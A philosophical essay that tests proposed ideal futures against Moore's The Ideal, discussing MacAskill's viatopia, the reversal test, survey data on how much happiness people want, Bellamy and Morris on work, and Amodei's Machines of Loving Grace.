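Ignorance may be a better reason for openness than disagreement. Moore gives an extreme version of this reason in *The Ideal*, where he admits that the best state might be made of things we can't imagine. He infers this from his principle of organic unities. If a whole can be better for leaving out some goods, the best whole might leave out all the goods we know. This shows only that the principle allows such a state, not that the state is at all likely.

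Moore denies that the possibility of unknown goods entitles anyone to prefer them to known ones, since we can't judge what we can't bring to mind. So a planner couldn't justify abolishing friendship to make room for something nobody has thought of yet.

That is surely right about the planner, but the rule seems slightly too strict. A girl who has never been in love can't really imagine it, but she can reasonably believe that it is better than her train set because adults who have had both tell her so. Nobody can tell us about goods that no one has experienced. But people who had only ever heard drums couldn't have imagined a symphony, and humans have made enough discoveries like that to suggest that more will come.

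So a defender of openness can say that she isn't choosing an unknown good over a known one. She just wants to keep the chance of finding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best future we can describe is worth 50 and we could start on it today. If we explore first, there is a 20% chance that we find a future worth 100, and otherwise we settle for the one worth 50. Exploring costs 5:

**0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 − 5 = 55**

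On these numbers we should explore. If exploring reduced the value by 15, the total would be 45 and we should start today instead. So ignorance isn't always a reason to stay open. Moore would also ask where the 100 came from. The sum includes the 50, so even someone who wants to keep looking has to judge how good the known futures are.

### A place to stop on the way

William MacAskill, co-author of *No Easy Eutopia*, thinks we should aim for a society that is well placed to do this exploring. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he calls such a society a *viatopia*, from the Latin for "by way of". He describes it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He is thinking of the period when artificial intelligence comes to far exceed human abilities, which he thinks will force people to make enormous decisions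 quickly.

MacAskill rejects utopianism because earlier generations were confident about their utopias, many of which look horrible to us. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one by one, as Popper advised, isn't enough when many huge problems arrive at once and we have to decide which to tackle first.

MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. The philosopher John Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that there are *societal* primary goods too, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend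 to win. He says the list is provisional. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), he compares the task to the American Constitutional Convention's, which locked in a process of deliberation instead of a particular outcome.

Nearly everything on MacAskill's list is a means, and he offers it as such, so he isn't making Moore's mistake. But we then have to ask what it is a means to. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the same essay as he posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more exact definition in a footnote. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of being certain to get a best feasible outcome. (He defines a best feasible outcome as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.) Suppose such an outcome is worth 100, and consider three invented societies:

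| Society | Where it may lead | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Certain to reach a future worth 40 | 40 | No |
| Well placed | 60% chance of a future worth 90, 40% chance of one worth 0 | 54 | Yes |
| Reckless | 51% chance of a future worth 100, 49% chance of extinction, worth 0 | 51 | Yes |

It is odd to call the reckless society a good place to aim for. MacAskill's other definition, for people who doubt that we can put numbers on value, requires a *very high* probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of a terrible one, which would exclude the reckless society. But on either definition, we can't tell which societies qualify without some view of how good their futures are. If the safe society's future were worth 80, it would be a viatopia after all.

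In a reply to MacAskill's post, David Mathers asks why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. The example of the teenager doesn't quite answer his question. We know that education will help her because millions of people have grown up and we have seen how their lives went, but nobody has seen how a civilisation's long-term future went.

A better answer is that some things help with almost any aim. Whatever turns out to be good, human extinction would probably prevent people from achieving it. But even this answer isn't neutral. A tranquilist who cares only about experiences thinks an empty world is as good as any, so she may not want to keep humanity going while people work out what is good.

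Another reader, Simon, suggests that markets could serve as a viatopia if governments taxed and regulated them well. Toby Ord answers that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, which could be true of a world where one person has a wonderful life and eight billion are miserable. Simon agrees that redistribution would be needed. Both judge markets by where they might lead, which seems the right way to judge any waystation.

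People also have to live in a viatopia, which might last for several generations. Popper said that we must not treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the happiness of later ones. A description of a viatopia that mentions only wealth, safety and debate leaves out the friendships and music of the people living there, just as the sample future did.

### Can we recognise good deliberation without knowing its result?

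MacAskill could say that we don't need to know where a society will end up if we can see that it is deliberating well. We can tell a fair trial from an unfair one without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. The judge should hear both sides and have no stake in the case. Popper recommends the same two rules for discussion in general.

The comparison is a good one, but we trust the rules of trials partly because we can sometimes check a verdict independently, as when DNA evidence shows that an innocent man went to prison. If trials with lawyers on both sides turned out to convict the innocent as often as the guilty, we would change the rules. When people deliberate about what is good in itself, the only comparable check is our own judgement. If a calm and well-informed assembly decided that friendship was worthless, most of us would suspect that its deliberation had gone wrong.

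A few judgements that we are very sure of may be enough to expose a bad process, without a complete list of goods before the deliberation starts. But if we were completely open about the result, we couldn't use even those judgements.

Wei Dai, another of MacAskill's readers, points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Everyone can therefore support the rule that better arguments should win while expecting it to favour their own side. Dai thinks we would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

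There may not be a single right way to reflect. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people can differ over how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. Two people might therefore reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. If what is good for each of us is whatever we would want after reflecting in our own way, both could be right. But then the members of a society that deliberated perfectly could still disagree about which future to aim for.

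### Would people agree, or make a deal?

*Convergence and Compromise* starts from the claim that the best futures are a narrow target and asks whether people would find it anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would come to accept the right view of what is good and also act on it.

People with very different values agree about a lot today, but much of this agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful on almost any view. A hedonist wants to cure malaria, and so does someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the hedonist may want to create a steady state of bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the other person will see little point in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close after ten metres,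 but not after a hundred miles.

This is awkward for viatopia, because its primary goods are the sort of thing people agree about now. That agreement could end just when society has enough of these goods and has to choose what to do next.

They don't find past moral progress very reassuring either. Oppressed groups won many of their rights by protesting and going on strike, but chickens and people who might never exist can't do that. Superintelligent advisers may not settle moral disagreements. If there are objective truths about value, people might find them too strange to want to act on. If there are none, even two hedonists might never agree about which experiences are best.

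Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. Suppose there are 100 galaxies and two groups start with 50 each. One group wants a pleasant, familiar utopia in the Milky Way and hardly cares about anything else. The other wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the first group keeps the Milky Way and sells its other 49 galaxies to the second, both can get nearly everything they want.

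The deal works because the groups want different things. If both wanted every galaxy, each for its own purpose, there would be little to trade. They might still find a use that suits them both, such as creating lives that are blissful and wise. But two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods can't find such a use.

Bargaining can also make things worse. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care pay him. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, on many moral views, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Trade also fails if a handful of people hold all the power, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. A good that none of the traders cares about gets no protection, however valuable it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that what ultimately matters is how good the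 world is after the trading is done.

MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. Both figures are guesses, but even with the higher one, he expects agreement and trade to achieve little without further effort.

The reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* who prefers steady improvement makes good use of this pessimism. They accept that the best futures are a narrow target, but compare society to a ship already drifting through better and worse parts of the sea. They suggest improving the ship so that it reliably moves into better water, and being content with a very good region that it won't easily drift out of.

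A viatopia is itself a sort of improved society, so the two sides are closer than they look. They differ over whether to settle for a very good future if that means never reaching a far better one. MacAskill would be reluctant to settle, while the reader might. To choose between them, we would have to know how much better the other future is and how likely society is to reach it. In either case, people have to be able to tell good futures from bad ones.

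Moorhouse describes another disagreement in the same thread. People with what he calls a "humanity forever" view think that a great future must be recognisably human in its values. Others think it would have to be radically different from the present, perhaps in the kind of beings who run it. Both groups want to avoid catastrophe. But the first group can't be indifferent to where an open process leads, because they would think the future had been lost if careful reflection gradually led our descendants to give up every value we recognise.

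### Valuing the process for itself

Some people may want exit, diversity and deliberation even when these don't lead to anything better. We can use the law-change question to check whether they do. Suppose everyone already lived in the community that suited her best, and always would. Would we lose anything by forbidding people to move to another community?

If the right to leave only protects people from bad communities, we would lose nothing by locking people into good ones. Anyone who still objects to the locks probably thinks that freedom is part of a good life, perhaps because staying is worth more when you could have left.

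Nozick's case for diversity rests mainly on its usefulness. Different people need different communities, and a varied society can cope better when conditions change. If everybody freely chose the same way of life, he would allow it. MacAskill now goes further. He told Wiblin he is developing a theory, the "saturation view", on which diversity is good in itself and extra copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. A universe filled with copies of the single best life would then be far from ideal, however happy everyone was. This is quite plausible, but anyone who accepts it has begun to list the goods that the best future contains.

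Deliberation can go on the list too. MacAskill defines an outcome as the *whole history* of a society, so people can count how a future was reached as part of its value. Suppose a kind dictator imposes a future in one history, and in another people choose the same future after a long public debate. Someone who thinks the second history is better treats the debate as part of a good future as well as a means to one. She then has to say how much the debate is worth. If another fifty years of it would delay the cure for a painful disease by fifty years, she has to weigh the debate against the pain before she can decide whether to continue.

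## What should a test of a proposed ideal require?

Someone who has to choose between fifty more years of debate and an earlier cure is comparing two whole futures and could easily overlook something in one of them. Moore's *The Ideal* contains most of what a checklist for such comparisons would need, though he never wrote one. His rule is that the best ideal we can construct has as many good things as possible and nothing bad or indifferent, except where leaving out a good thing, or including a bad or indifferent one, makes the whole better.

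We can apply this rule to a particular proposal in seven steps, some of which are Moore's and some of which are additions:

1. Say whether the proposal describes the Absolute Good, the Human Good or just something very good, and which laws and circumstances it holds fixed. (Moore distinguished the three senses. Listing the fixed facts is an addition.)
2. Sort every item into ends, constituents and means. (The distinctions are Moore's, but he didn't ask authors to sort every item.)
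3. For each means, say which good it serves and why people can't get that good without it. (Moore complained about means that nobody seemed to need. Writing down the reason is an addition.)
4. Add each known good that the author left out, and ask whether the whole gets worse. If nobody can show that it does, the good stays in. (This is Moore's.)
5. Take away each item in turn and ask what we would lose. (This follows from Moore's rule.)
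6. Compare the whole with its rivals, and claim only that it is better than those. (This is Moore's.)
7. Check the judgement for bias. (This is an addition.)

### What the steps can miss

Listing the fixed facts lets readers check the rest of the description. For example, an author who holds today's medicine fixed can't also promise that nobody dies of cancer. But she may be wrong about which facts are fixed. Someone describing the Human Good in 1800 would have assumed that a message to Australia must take months.

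The sorting depends on the law-change question and the isolation test, which both rely on judgements about imaginary cases. Some items, such as conversation between friends, also belong in two groups. An author who can't decide where an item belongs should ask whether the choice matters. For example, if she is unsure whether knowledge is an end or only part of one, she will include it either way.

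Even if something is necessary for a goal, it may not be worth having. A dam may be the only way to bring electricity to a valley and still not be worth building if it would flood a village.

We can add only the missing goods we know about. Adding them one at a time can also mislead us, because of organic unities. If nobody in a future can see, for example, adding paintings will look pointless until we also add sight. In the Human Good, adding something also means giving something else up. If an orchestra would need forty people who would otherwise be nurses, the author has a real argument for leaving it out.

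Taking items away differs from asking the law-change question because here we let the consequences follow. Sewers are only a means, but removing them would be a disaster in the world the author describes, so she should keep them. This step can go wrong when two items do the same job. If a town has two bridges, it can lose either one without much trouble, but a planner who therefore removed both would divide the town.

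Comparing a proposal with its rivals shows only that it is better than those rivals, and authors are tempted to choose easy ones, such as a city with the plague, which is worse than almost any utopia. The comparison also doesn't settle what anyone should do, because aiming for the better future may be much riskier.

### The reversal test

People usually imagine an ideal future by starting from the present, so they may keep some of its features just because they are used to them. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. All of them chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60% chose to keep it, and only 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58% chose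 to keep it, and only 6% chose the reliable service. Some customers may have needed reliable power more than others, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if most of them already had the service that suited them best.

The reversal test is a way to detect this bias. Suppose someone thinks the world would be worse if people lived longer. We ask her whether it would be better if they died sooner. If she says that would be worse too, she must think the present lifespan is about right, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, we should suspect that she prefers it because it is familiar.

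Bostrom and Ord argue that a quantity like lifespan could take many values, and that very few of them are so good that both a small increase and a small decrease would make things worse. Similarly, a thermostat that nobody has adjusted is unlikely to be set at exactly the most comfortable temperature.

One of Bostrom and Ord's examples is *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The Council worried that a life might be worth less if its end were too far away. It noticed that this might be a reason to undo some of the last century's gains in life expectancy, but said it wouldn't want to do that, and also denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the Council then dropped the subject. If it thought that both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it should have explained why.

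The cost of changing is sometimes a good reason to stay as we are, even if our present state isn't the best. If everyone became four inches taller, for example, we would have to replace a lot of clothes, cars and doorways and would gain almost nothing.

Bostrom and Ord add a second stage, the *double reversal test*, to find out whether such costs explain someone's reluctance. Suppose pollution is about to shorten everyone's life by ten years, and a treatment that permanently slows ageing would exactly make up for it. Most people would want the treatment. Many years later the pollution clears, so everyone can expect to live ten years longer than before the pollution. Should they take up heavy smoking to bring their lifespan back down? If not, it seems that ten more years would have been worth having all along, even counting the trouble of adjusting to them.

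Clarke (2016) objects that people can justify preferring the status quo in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that their test is useful in fewer cases than they think. The second point seems right about ideal futures, which often involve enormous changes. Someone who thinks a life of 10,000 years would be too long and one of 40 too short need not think 80 is best, since she might prefer 150. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less decisive when a change is very large.

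Many of the changes in a utopia aren't changes in quantity. If a reader objects to a world without marriage, for example, there is no opposite change to ask her about. A person who passes the test may still be biased in other ways, such as by being too fond of anything new.

### How much happiness would people choose?

An author also has to decide how much of each good thing to include. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, tested whether people would take as much as they could get. They asked people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, and to say how long they would like to live and how intelligent they would like to be.

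The first study had 2,392 participants in nine places, including Peru, Russia and Japan. The second had 5,650 participants in 27 countries after the researchers removed people who failed their checks, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 6,239.

On average, people wanted about 70 to 80 out of 100. In the first study, more than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose maximum happiness. The median participant wanted to live to 90 if she aged normally, and to 120 if a pill gave her eternal youth. Only 29% wanted to live forever.

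This result may be weaker evidence against an ideal of perfect happiness than it looks, because the top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". Someone who chose 80 may have wanted to be able to grieve for a friend or cry at a film. If so, she was keeping what Moore called mixed goods rather than turning down a good thing. The top of the freedom scale was "absolute freedom", which some people may have taken to include the freedom to drive on either side of the road.

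The answers about lifespan are harder to explain in this way. People who expect to be frail at 95 have a good reason not to want many years after that, but the pill removes it. The reversal test is worth trying on someone who would take the pill and still want to die at 80. She might pass it, for instance because she doesn't want to outlive her husband.

People's answers also varied with where they lived. Hornsey and colleagues expected people to want less in places influenced by traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism, which teach that good and bad experiences depend on each other. They called these cultures *holistic*. In the second study, the average ideal across the five scales was 72 in holistic cultures and 78 elsewhere. In both studies, the median ideal lifespan with the pill was 100 in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere.

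People in mostly Muslim Indonesia and the mostly Christian Philippines wanted more than people in almost any other country, so the difference wasn't simply between Asia and the rest of the world. But the researchers classified whole countries and didn't measure how individuals think, so something else about those countries could explain the result. They also found no reliable difference overall when they asked about the ideal *society*.

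This suggests that readers who want the same things as an author may still want them in different amounts. It doesn't show how much happiness would be best, since people may be wrong about that.

### Running the test on the sample future

The sample future describes the Human Good, but its author doesn't say what she is holding fixed. Medicine must be far better than ours, since nobody falls ill, and yet there is still enough work for everyone. Perhaps she is thinking of the next century or so, when children will still be born ignorant and people will still die. (It isn't clear what they would die of if nobody fell ill, so "nobody is ill for long" would be safer.)

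One way to sort her items is:

| Item | Sorted as | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody falls ill | Absence of an evil, and a means | Illness hurts, and it keeps people from doing other things |
| Nobody is poor | Absence of an evil, and a means | People who are worrying about food can't enjoy much else |
| Peace | Mainly a means | War kills people and ruins the lives of many who survive |
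| Freedom to say what one thinks | Mainly a means | Without it, people can't expose mistakes and corruption |
| Freedom to live as one chooses | Constituent | A good life is better if the person chose it |
| Work for everyone | Means | People need an income and something worthwhile to do |
| School for every child | Means | Many children would learn much less without it |

The absence of an evil isn't an end, a constituent or a means, but Moore's rule covers it by excluding anything bad.

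The weakest reason in the table is the one for work. We don't seem to lose much if we take away the guarantee of a job but keep the income and the worthwhile activity. But a child whose parents can't read will probably lose a great deal if we take away schools.

Next we add what is missing. Friendship and the enjoyment of beauty would make nothing in the description worse, so they go in. After these changes, the sample future might read:

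> Nobody is poor, and nobody is ill for long. Nations are at peace. People have plenty of time for their friends and families, and for music, wild places or whatever else they find beautiful. They choose how to live and say what they think. Every child goes to school and can discover things there. People share the necessary work, and nobody has to spend her life on the dull parts.

This seems better than the first version, and certainly better than the present. Its author can't claim much more than that, because a reader can easily think of another rival, such as the same future with machines doing the dull work. Unless somebody loves doing that work, the rival is better still, and the author should either adopt it or explain why it is impossible.

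She should also check why she likes her own version. It has schools, jobs and families, so it might appeal to her mainly because it resembles the life she has. If she thinks people would be worse off working less than they do now, she could ask whether they would be better off working more.

### Bellamy's Boston

Working less was a central part of Edward Bellamy's ideal. In his novel *Looking Backward* (1888), Julian West wakes up in Boston in the year 2000 and learns from his host, Dr Leete, that the nation now runs all industry. People join an "industrial army" at 21 and retire at 45. They usually live to 85 to 90, so they work for little more than a quarter of their lives.

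Bellamy does well on several of the steps. He treats work as a means, and Dr Leete describes it as a duty people must finish before they can give themselves fully to what matters. For some that is science or art, and for others it is travel and the company of old friends. So Bellamy includes the goods that Moore thought most utopians forget.

He also gives reasons for what he leaves out. His Boston has no prisons because people used to commit nearly all crimes out of want or greed, and the nation now provides for everyone and prevents anyone from piling up wealth. This explanation is probably too optimistic, but it is a claim about causes that readers can dispute.

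The designer and poet William Morris was also a socialist, but he disliked the book. In a review for the paper *Commonweal*, also titled *Looking Backward* (1889), he grants that Bellamy's Boston would be a great improvement on the present. But he thinks Bellamy is too satisfied with modern life and wants only to remove its injustice, misery and waste. This is very close to Moore's complaint about utopians. Morris says variety of life is as much an aim of true communism as equality, and that free and happy people can't do without art. He is also horrified by compulsory retirement: "think of a man of forty-five changing all his habits suddenly".

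Morris wants small communities in which every citizen feels responsible for how things run, whereas Bellamy wants one enormous national organisation. Bellamy replied in 1891, in his own review of Morris's utopian novel *News from Nowhere*, that however good people become, they will still need a great deal of organisation to produce and distribute things. Morris's England appears to have no central government, and Bellamy complained that Morris doesn't explain how anyone runs the railways.

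The complaint is fair, and it shows a gap in the seven steps. They require a reason for every means an author includes, but an author who mentions no means has nothing to justify. For the Human Good, we should also ask how people would get each end.

### Should work be shorter or more pleasant?

Morris and Bellamy disagree mainly about work. Morris says Bellamy's only idea for making work bearable is to reduce the amount of it by inventing more and more machines. He thinks this won't succeed, because people have always used about as much energy as they could, and new powers bring new wants. (A family that buys a washing machine may wash its clothes more often.) Morris would rather reduce the *pain* in work until it is no longer a pain. People would then work for pleasure, so nobody would have to find a new incentive to replace the fear of starvation.

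Morris isn't entirely fair to Bellamy, since Dr Leete says work in the new Boston is usually not unpleasant and is often inspiring. But Dr Leete also says people look forward to turning 45, when they stop working, as boys once looked forward to turning 21. That would be odd if they found their work inspiring.

To compare the two proposals, suppose that people have sixteen waking hours a day, that an hour of leisure is worth 2, and that an hour of work is now worth −1:

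| | Hours of work | Value of an hour of work | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | −1 | 8 × −1 + 8 × 2 = 8 |
| Less work | 4 | −1 | 4 × −1 + 12 × 2 = 20 |
| Pleasant work | 8 | 1 | 8 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 24 |
| Less work, and pleasant | 4 | 1 | 4 × 1 + 12 × 2 = 28 |

On these numbers, making work pleasant does more good than halving it, but doing both is better than either. So to show that we shouldn't reduce work, Morris would have to argue that it could be at least as good as what people would do instead, not just that it could be pleasant. If an hour of work were worth 3, eight hours of it would give a total of 40 and four hours only 36.

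That may well be true of Morris's own work, since many people would rather design a tapestry than lie on a beach, but it is less likely to be true of mending sewers. The obvious compromise is to let machines do the work that nobody can make pleasant and leave the rest to people. Morris could accept this if he turned out to be wrong about new wants.

His review doesn't settle whether work is good in itself. He says pleasure is the true incentive to work, but a person can enjoy doing something that is only a means. He calls art both the "necessary expression" and the "indispensable instrument" of human happiness, so he seems to regard it as both a part of happiness and a means to it.

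According to Bellamy, the characters in Morris's *News from Nowhere* fear running out of work more than anything else. This fear makes most sense if they believe that work is good in itself, but only while somebody needs what it produces. If they valued work only as a means, they should be glad to run out of it, and if they thought making pots was good whether or not anyone needed pots, they could go on making them forever. They could also just be afraid of getting bored. But if they do believe that work is good in itself only while it is needed, Bellamy's machines would take something valuable from them even if they had plenty of other things to enjoy.

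In *The English Utopia*, Morton (1952) accuses Bellamy of valuing mechanical inventions for their own sake, which would be a clear case of treating a means as good in itself. The accusation seems wrong, because on Morris's account the machines are there to reduce work. If Bellamy made a mistake, it was to treat an end as a means by assuming that necessary work has no value beyond what it produces.

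Morris says the only safe way to read a utopia is as an expression of its author's temperament. He thinks Bellamy's ideal is the life of a hard-working, middle-class professional man, without the injustice that then supported it. The same advice applies to Morris, a craftsman who imagined a country full of people who love making things, and to Moore, a Cambridge philosopher who concluded that the best things in the world are friends and works of art. This doesn't make any of them wrong, but each should have been a little suspicious of an ideal that suited him so well.

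### Amodei's better world

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI systems that are more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He describes what the world might be like five to ten years after they appear, if everything goes right. He says that people need something to hope for as well as something to fear. He presents this future as plausible and much better than the present, not as the best possible one, so we should compare it mainly with the world we have.

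Amodei is unusually clear about the limits he assumes. AI can't break the laws of physics or make cells grow much faster, and it has to respect people's laws and habits. He leaves out copying human minds into computers because he thinks it would probably take longer than ten years. He also explains how he expects each improvement to happen. For example, he thinks AI could do most of the work of biologists, and so fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten. That might prevent most cancers and double the human lifespan to 150. He calls all of this guesswork, but he gives readers plenty to check.

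Amodei's essay resembles a longer version of the original sample future, since four of its five topics are physical health, mental health, poverty, and peace and government. But it also goes beyond removing evils. Amodei thinks people could spend more of their lives in moments of love, beauty and creative inspiration, and that meaning comes mostly from human relationships. He says much less about these things than about biology. This is mostly reasonable in an essay about what AI could improve, since people will presumably still have friends after cancer is cured. Taking friendship for granted is riskier in a world where machines do nearly everything that people now do for one another.

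The fifth topic is work and meaning, which Amodei finds harder than the others. He says his discussion is short because he has no clear answers. He argues that an activity doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and he enjoys trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain even though others are much faster. This is a good answer for someone who minds being outperformed, but it will be less comforting to a nurse who wants her patients to need her.

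On the whole, Amodei's world does seem much better than ours, which is what he set out to describe. He goes further and suggests that many different attempts to imagine a good world "inevitably lead roughly here", although he admits that not everyone will share its values. Bellamy and Morris both wanted to abolish poverty and class privilege, but they disagreed about cities, machines, government and work.

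Even a very long life doesn't appeal to everyone. At least half the participants in the first study by Hornsey and colleagues wanted to live no longer than 120 years, even with eternal youth. Amodei's future could still suit them, because he hopes people will eventually be able to live as long as they want.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is mainly about the dangers on the way. He describes his 2024 essay as a dream of a civilisation that has reached adulthood and dealt with the risks, and says it is deeply unclear whether our institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to get. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the newer essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The dangers don't make the world Amodei described in 2024 any less good, but a reader could agree that it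 would be much better than ours and still think that trying to reach it in ten years isn't worth the risk.
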